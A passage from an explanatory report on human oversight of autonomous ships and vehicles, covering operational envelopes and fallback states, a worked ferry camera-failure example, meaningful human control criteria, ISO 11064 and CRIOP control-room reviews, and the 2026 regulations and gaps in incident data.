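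Hoem's doctoral thesis, *Risk Assessment in the Design phase of Maritime Autonomous Ships* (2022), adds that safety analysis is too often a separate job that only checks whether a finished design meets a target, when changes are already expensive. *CRIOP*, a handbook on reviewing control rooms by Johnsen, Bjørkli and colleagues (2011), gives the rule of thumb that a change costing 1 to 10 kroner during analysis costs 1,000 to 10,000 once the centre is in operation. The exact factors of ten are too neat to be measurements, and the cost also depends on what is changed, since a screen is cheaper to alter than a wall. But it is hard to dispute that later changes cost more.

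### The operational envelope

For ships, the first two steps produce an operational envelope. An operating domain might only exclude fog, but an envelope must also specify what the ship does if it meets fog anyway, and who is responsible for doing it.

The term now has an official definition in the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted in 2026. The Code distinguishes the envelope of the whole ship from the design domain of each system on board. A ship that loses one system but can still operate within its envelope is in a "degraded state". A ship that can no longer stay within its envelope must enter a predefined fallback state, and if that fails, a contingency plan applies. For example, if a ship has two radars and its envelope requires one, losing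 one radar puts it in a degraded state and losing both triggers the fallback.

Depending on the risk, IMO wants more than one independent fallback available at any time. The obvious fallback for a ferry is to hold position, but it can't do that if its positioning system has failed. In an early test in Trondheim, the positioning system on a small-scale version of AutoFerry dropped out, and the ferry ran into the harbour.

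### A ferry loses its camera

In an example with assumed figures, a similar ferry carrying passengers is approaching a quay at 2 metres a second, or about 4 knots, when its forward camera fails 120 metres out. The ferry needs 20 metres to stop, and the designers want it to stop at least 40 metres from the quay. It must therefore start braking by the time it is 60 metres away, which is 30 seconds after the camera fails.

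In the earlier time budget for a ship approaching an unidentified echo, an operator who was already watching needed a minute and a half, and a busy one needed almost four minutes. Both would be too slow here, so the ferry has to brake on its own. The operator decides how to finish the trip, because that decision can wait. The designers' table would have one row for this situation, shown vertically here to fit the page.

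| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Situation | Forward camera fails 120 m from the quay |
| The ferry's task | Raise the alert, brake within 30 seconds, stop 40 m out and hold position |
| The operator's task | Choose between docking slowly, going back and sending help |
| Deadline | 10 minutes after the failure, when another ferry needs the space |
| Information needed | Which sensors still work, a live view of the berth, nearby boats, wind and current, the state of the passengers |
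| Display | One alert that opens all of this, with the age of every picture |
| Staffing | Someone who can start on the problem within 6 minutes and speak to the passengers |
| If nobody answers | The ferry returns to the other quay, using its rear camera |
| If positioning fails too | The ferry backs away from the quay and anchors |
| Passing the rehearsal | Operators busy with another ferry choose safely within 10 minutes, including when there is a kayak in the berth |

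Filling in the row reveals a missing piece of equipment. The operator needs to see the berth, but the camera that showed it has just failed. A laser scanner on the ferry might pick up a kayak, though AutoFerry's own analysts worried about kayaks, among other hazards, because they are hard to detect. The cheapest solution is probably a fixed camera on the quay. It should have its own power and network connection so that one fault cannot disable both cameras.

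The row also depends on the ferry's software detecting that the camera has failed. A black picture is easy to detect. To detect a picture frozen on an empty berth, the software has to check the age of each frame, and to detect spray on the lens, it has to compare the picture with the scanner data. The rehearsal should include a frozen picture that the software misses, because the table has no alert for that case and the operator will have to notice it unaided.

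A full table for even a short crossing could have a hundred rows, and it will still miss combinations nobody thought of. It is mainly useful for finding the rows where the deadline is shorter than the time a person needs.

### A test that a design can fail

In Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, Gunhild Sætren, a professor who studies safety, says that meaningful control requires real authority, situation awareness, time and a genuine ability to intervene. She says an emergency stop button or a final approval step is not enough, although many systems have one and their makers can claim on that basis that a human is in control.

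Those four conditions can be used to test each row of the table, and a design fails a row if it misses any of them. The ferry meets the time condition because even a busy operator has about six minutes to spare, but without the quay camera it fails the awareness condition. The Cruise car in San Francisco failed the time condition because it was moving again before staff could act. The Waymo car stuck on Interstate 280 failed the condition on ability to intervene because the remote staff could not get it out.

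Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, use two conditions that philosophers developed for such control. "Tracking" means that the machine's behaviour responds to human reasons, such as not injuring anyone. "Tracing" means that at least one person involved in its design or operation understands both what the machine can do and their own responsibility for what it does.

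Their plain-language version, Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), *Automated Vehicles*, gives the example of a driverless car blocked by double-parked cars. The car will not cross the solid centre line on its own, but a traffic control centre can permit it to do so this once. The line is there because of oncoming traffic, so the decision satisfies tracking if someone checks for that traffic. It satisfies tracing only if the person who gives permission knows that they are responsible for the check. The Predator B flight would have failed tracing because its pilot had not finished handover training.

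Tracing is good at exposing gaps in responsibility, but it is harder to measure than Sætren's conditions. A designer can time an operator, but has to define what counts as "understands" before testing for it. Either test is easy to pass if the designers choose the threshold afterwards, so they should write down beforehand how many operators must succeed, in how many runs, and how busy those operators will be.

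The MASS Code requires that operators get "ample time and sufficient information" to take charge. IMO also wants them to be always able and prepared to take over autonomous functions without risk to the outcome. A ship with a 30-second deadline cannot meet these requirements if they are read literally, and Bainbridge's argument suggests that a person who has been watching quietly for hours is poorly prepared. The requirements make sense only for functions that the designers have deliberately left to people, and only with a fallback that gives operators enough time to take over.

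### ISO 11064 and CRIOP

ISO 11064 is the international standard for the ergonomic design of control centres. Its parts cover rooms, workstations, displays and controls, lighting and noise, and how to evaluate the result. ISO 11064 starts from the work to be done, whereas the office standard that Waraich studied starts from devices such as keyboards. ISO 11064 divides a project into clarification, analysis, conceptual design, detailed design, and operation with feedback. Designers are supposed to analyse the tasks, involve users throughout, document their decisions and repeat steps as they learn more.

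A designer can follow all of this and still produce a bad control room, so someone has to check the result. One method for doing this is CRIOP, maintained by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. It came out of a project that ran from 1985 to 1990 with support from the oil companies Norsk Hydro, Saga and Elf, and its name originally stood for "Crisis Intervention in Offshore Production".

The reviewers first collect drawings and procedures and assemble a group of experienced operators, designers and managers. Johnsen and colleagues estimate in the 2011 handbook that the work takes two to five days, while SINTEF's poster *CRIOP* gives two to four days plus preparation. The group starts with checklists on seven topics: layout, working environment, control and safety systems, job organisation, procedures, training, and operations shared between sites.

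The group then works through scenarios. The handbook has seven ready-made ones, including a gas leak, a blackout, and a combined failure of computer systems and communications. According to SINTEF's *The CRIOP methodology step by step*, the group examines whether the operator could notice a problem, interpret it, decide what to do and do it. For the ferry, the group would ask whether an operator watching a different ferry would notice the alert, and whether the berth view is on the same screen as the docking command. For every "no", the group lists a change and names someone responsible for it.

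In the latest edition of *CRIOP*, Johnsen, Thieme and colleagues (2025) present the checklists as covering "work as imagined" and the scenarios as exploring "work as done". The second label is rather strong, because people round a table describe what they think they would do, usually with the whole problem in view. They cannot discover, for example, that they would have needed three minutes to find the right ferry. Such a review is a good way to find missing information and unclear responsibilities cheaply, but checking whether operators can meet deadlines requires a simulator.

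The standard scenarios also come from oil platforms, where a control room usually oversees one installation. A robotaxi centre needs at least one scenario in which hundreds of cars send help requests at once. Testing a scenario like the San Francisco power cut, with the number of staff actually on duty, might well have shown that requests would queue.

### Do the reviews prevent accidents?

SINTEF's brochure *CRIOP* says the method has prevented accidents in the Norwegian oil industry for 15 years. This may be true, but the brochure offers no comparison to support it. Offshore safety also depends on equipment, training and regulation, all of which changed over the same period. The method's popularity isn't evidence that it works either, because, according to the brochure, companies may need a review like this to comply with safety regulations.

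The evidence for remote ship operation is a case study. Hoem adapted the scenario part of CRIOP and tried it on a prototype of the control interface for an autonomous city ferry. *Human‑centred risk assessment for a land‑based control interface for an autonomous vessel* reports the trial and focuses on the switch from autonomous to manual mode in critical situations. The trial shows that the method can reveal safety problems at the prototype stage. It could not show that the method reduces accidents, because the ferry was not in service. Hoem calls the result an initial framework that needs further testing. The trial was also not fully independent, because Stig Ole Johnsen, the CRIOP handbook's first author, co-supervised Hoem's thesis.

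Aviation provides some indirect support. Calvert and colleagues attribute its low accident rate partly to gradual automation, design with users and systematic reporting of incidents. They also give a counterexample: two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. The pilots did not know the plane had a new automatic control system, and they could not intervene successfully when its sensors failed. This happened in the industry with the best record for human-factors work, so having a process does not guarantee that it will cover the critical parts of a system.

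Accidents are too rare for a direct test, but researchers could run a smaller one. They could plant known faults in several prototype control rooms, have some groups review the designs with CRIOP and others in their usual way, and count the faults each group finds. They could then have operators use the original and corrected designs in a simulator. This would at least distinguish reviews that find serious faults from those that list many trivial ones.

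### What the rules require at the end of 2026

Governments have regulated control centres piecemeal, and several of the rules are voluntary, temporary or not yet in force.

| Rules | What they cover | Status |
|---|---|---|
| IMO's MASS Code | Autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships | Voluntary since 1 July 2026 |
| Germany's Road Traffic Act and its 2022 ordinance | Driverless vehicles with a remote "technical supervisor" | In force |
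| Germany's remote driving ordinance | Vehicles that a person drives from a distance | In force since 1 December 2025, as a five-year trial |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Self-driving vehicles and the companies that run them | Passed, with the main scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
| California's DMV rules | Driverless cars and trucks | Announced in 2026 |
| US drone rules, Part 107 | Small drones that stay within sight, unless the operator has a waiver | In force |
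| US drone rules, Part 108 | Drones beyond the pilot's sight | Text as proposed in August 2025 |
| US federal bill on driverless cars | Emergency hotlines, electronic road closures and performance standards | Proposed |

The MASS Code covers control centres themselves in the most detail. Its lower size limit is 500 gross tonnage (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026). The code does not apply to passenger ferries, so it would not bind the ferry in the example, but the ferry's designers would do well to consult it. IMO expects a mandatory version by July 2030, to take effect on 1 January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships*).

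The Code sets no numerical limit on **latency**. It requires a connection good enough for safe operation, with latency as one of the factors to consider, and the connection must keep its full capacity after any single failure. Germany's Road Traffic Act similarly requires a "sufficiently stable" radio link, but it also makes the vehicle's keeper store data on latency and bandwidth when certain events occur. This requirement is modest but very useful, because an investigator can then find out how old the operator's picture was.

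Rules on **qualifications** differ more. The IMO wants remote operators to meet at least the international qualification standard for seafarers and to have extra training in remote work. Germany's 2022 ordinance requires a technical supervisor to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, and a driving licence. The American proposal for drones would instead make the company responsible, through a named operations supervisor and flight coordinators, none of whom would need pilot certificates. The evidence, including the comparison of navigators with video gamers, doesn't settle which approach is better.

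The rules on where remote drivers may sit are least settled in Britain. In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales advised the government to ban remote driving from abroad until countries agree on how to enforce the law. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with vehicles that drive themselves.

The Code sets no fixed ratio of ships to control centre staff. Each ship needs its own document on minimum staffing at the centre, and a centre with several ships also needs an overall plan that every flag state involved approves. There must be enough staff for failures and emergencies as well as normal operation. If a centre approved for one ship adds a second, the authorities may need to review the approval. As the robotaxi example showed, a fixed ratio would be a poorer rule. The American drone proposal would instead limit fleet size under its simpler permits, for instance to 100 delivery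 drones.

The rules largely agree on what should happen when the link is lost. German law requires a driverless vehicle to reach a minimal-risk state by itself if the connection breaks. The IMO Code calls for the centre to monitor the connection constantly and for the ship to enter a fallback state when necessary. The Code also has rules for transferring control between stations, which would have helped the Predator B crew. Only one location can have control at a time, everyone can see which one it is, and the ship is never without control during the switch.

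California's clearest limits concern people outside the centre: 30 seconds to answer emergency crews and two minutes to direct cars out of a closed area.

### Numbers or goals?

California's rule sets a limit of 30 seconds, while the IMO's uses the phrase "ample time". Anyone with a phone and a watch can check the 30-second limit. A company knows exactly what it has to achieve and cannot claim that a 53-minute wait complies. But a company can meet the limit and still leave the road blocked.

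A single latency limit would also mean little unless it specified where the measurement starts and ends, as the figures for the Luxembourg test car showed. Nor would one limit suit every task, since a person choosing a berth for a stationary ferry can tolerate a much longer delay than a remote driver can.

Goals avoid this, and they don't tie designs to the technology that existed when the goals were written. Their weakness is that "ample" means whatever the approving authority accepts. Shipowners can register a ship in a different country, so an owner who finds one country too strict has a commercial reason to try another.

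The MASS Code contains the beginnings of a compromise. The record that accompanies a control centre's certificate has a space for latency, bandwidth and reliability, so the owner has to commit to figures for that ship and centre, and inspectors can measure against them. Owners could commit to operators' response times in the same way, using the figures in the "deadline" column of the table. Fixed limits would still be useful where the harm is well understood and the measurement is simple, as with the speed of a remotely driven car or the time to answer an ambulance crew.

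### The missing incident data

Both kinds of rule need evidence that hardly anyone collects. A regulator setting a latency limit has to know at what delay operators begin to make dangerous mistakes in service, and one setting a goal has to know whether centres are meeting it. IMO asks for the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, but Hoem concludes that accurate numerical estimates of the risk are not feasible with so little operating data. When the small ferry in Trondheim hit the harbour, Norway's maritime authority did not require anyone to collect data on such failures systematically.

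Even when there are data, comparing autonomous ships with ordinary ships by the number of accidents alone would make the autonomous ships look safer than they are. Wróbel and colleagues, cited by Calvert and colleagues, reviewed 100 shipping accidents. They judged that autonomous ships would have been less likely to run aground, but that groundings and fires would have had worse consequences because nobody would be on board to deal with them.

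Existing reporting rules mostly cover events that cause injury or damage. NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of driverless cars since 2021. Drone pilots under Part 107 must report serious injuries, and damage above $500 to other people's property. Such rules can miss errors that cause no harm, such as the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin or the wrong entries that one of Waraich's drone operators admitted to. German law goes further and requires vehicle keepers to store data on near-accidents and on interventions by the technical supervisor, and authorities can request this data.

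The MASS Code requires ships to keep logs for at least 30 days and hand them over on request. The logs must be detailed enough to reconstruct the automation's decisions and the remote operator's part in them. But 30 days is short for a fault that people notice only when it recurs. If a camera freezes once every two months and nobody reports it, no investigator will request the log, and it may be deleted before the next freeze.

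People also need to be able to report their own mistakes without expecting punishment. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake, which is a reasonable safety measure but gives agents a reason not to report errors that nobody else noticed. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. Britain's 2024 Act provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles, with the aim of reducing future risk, not assigning blame.

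IMO's voluntary period could fill part of the gap at sea. Its safety committee planned to begin work in December 2026 on a framework for an "experience-building phase", whose results are to shape the mandatory Code. A useful report would record what the machine detected, what was on the operator's screen, how old the picture was, what the operator did and how long it took. It would also need the hours of operation and the number of requests for help. Without those, readers could not tell whether a centre that reports ten frozen cameras is the worst in the fleet or the only one counting them.
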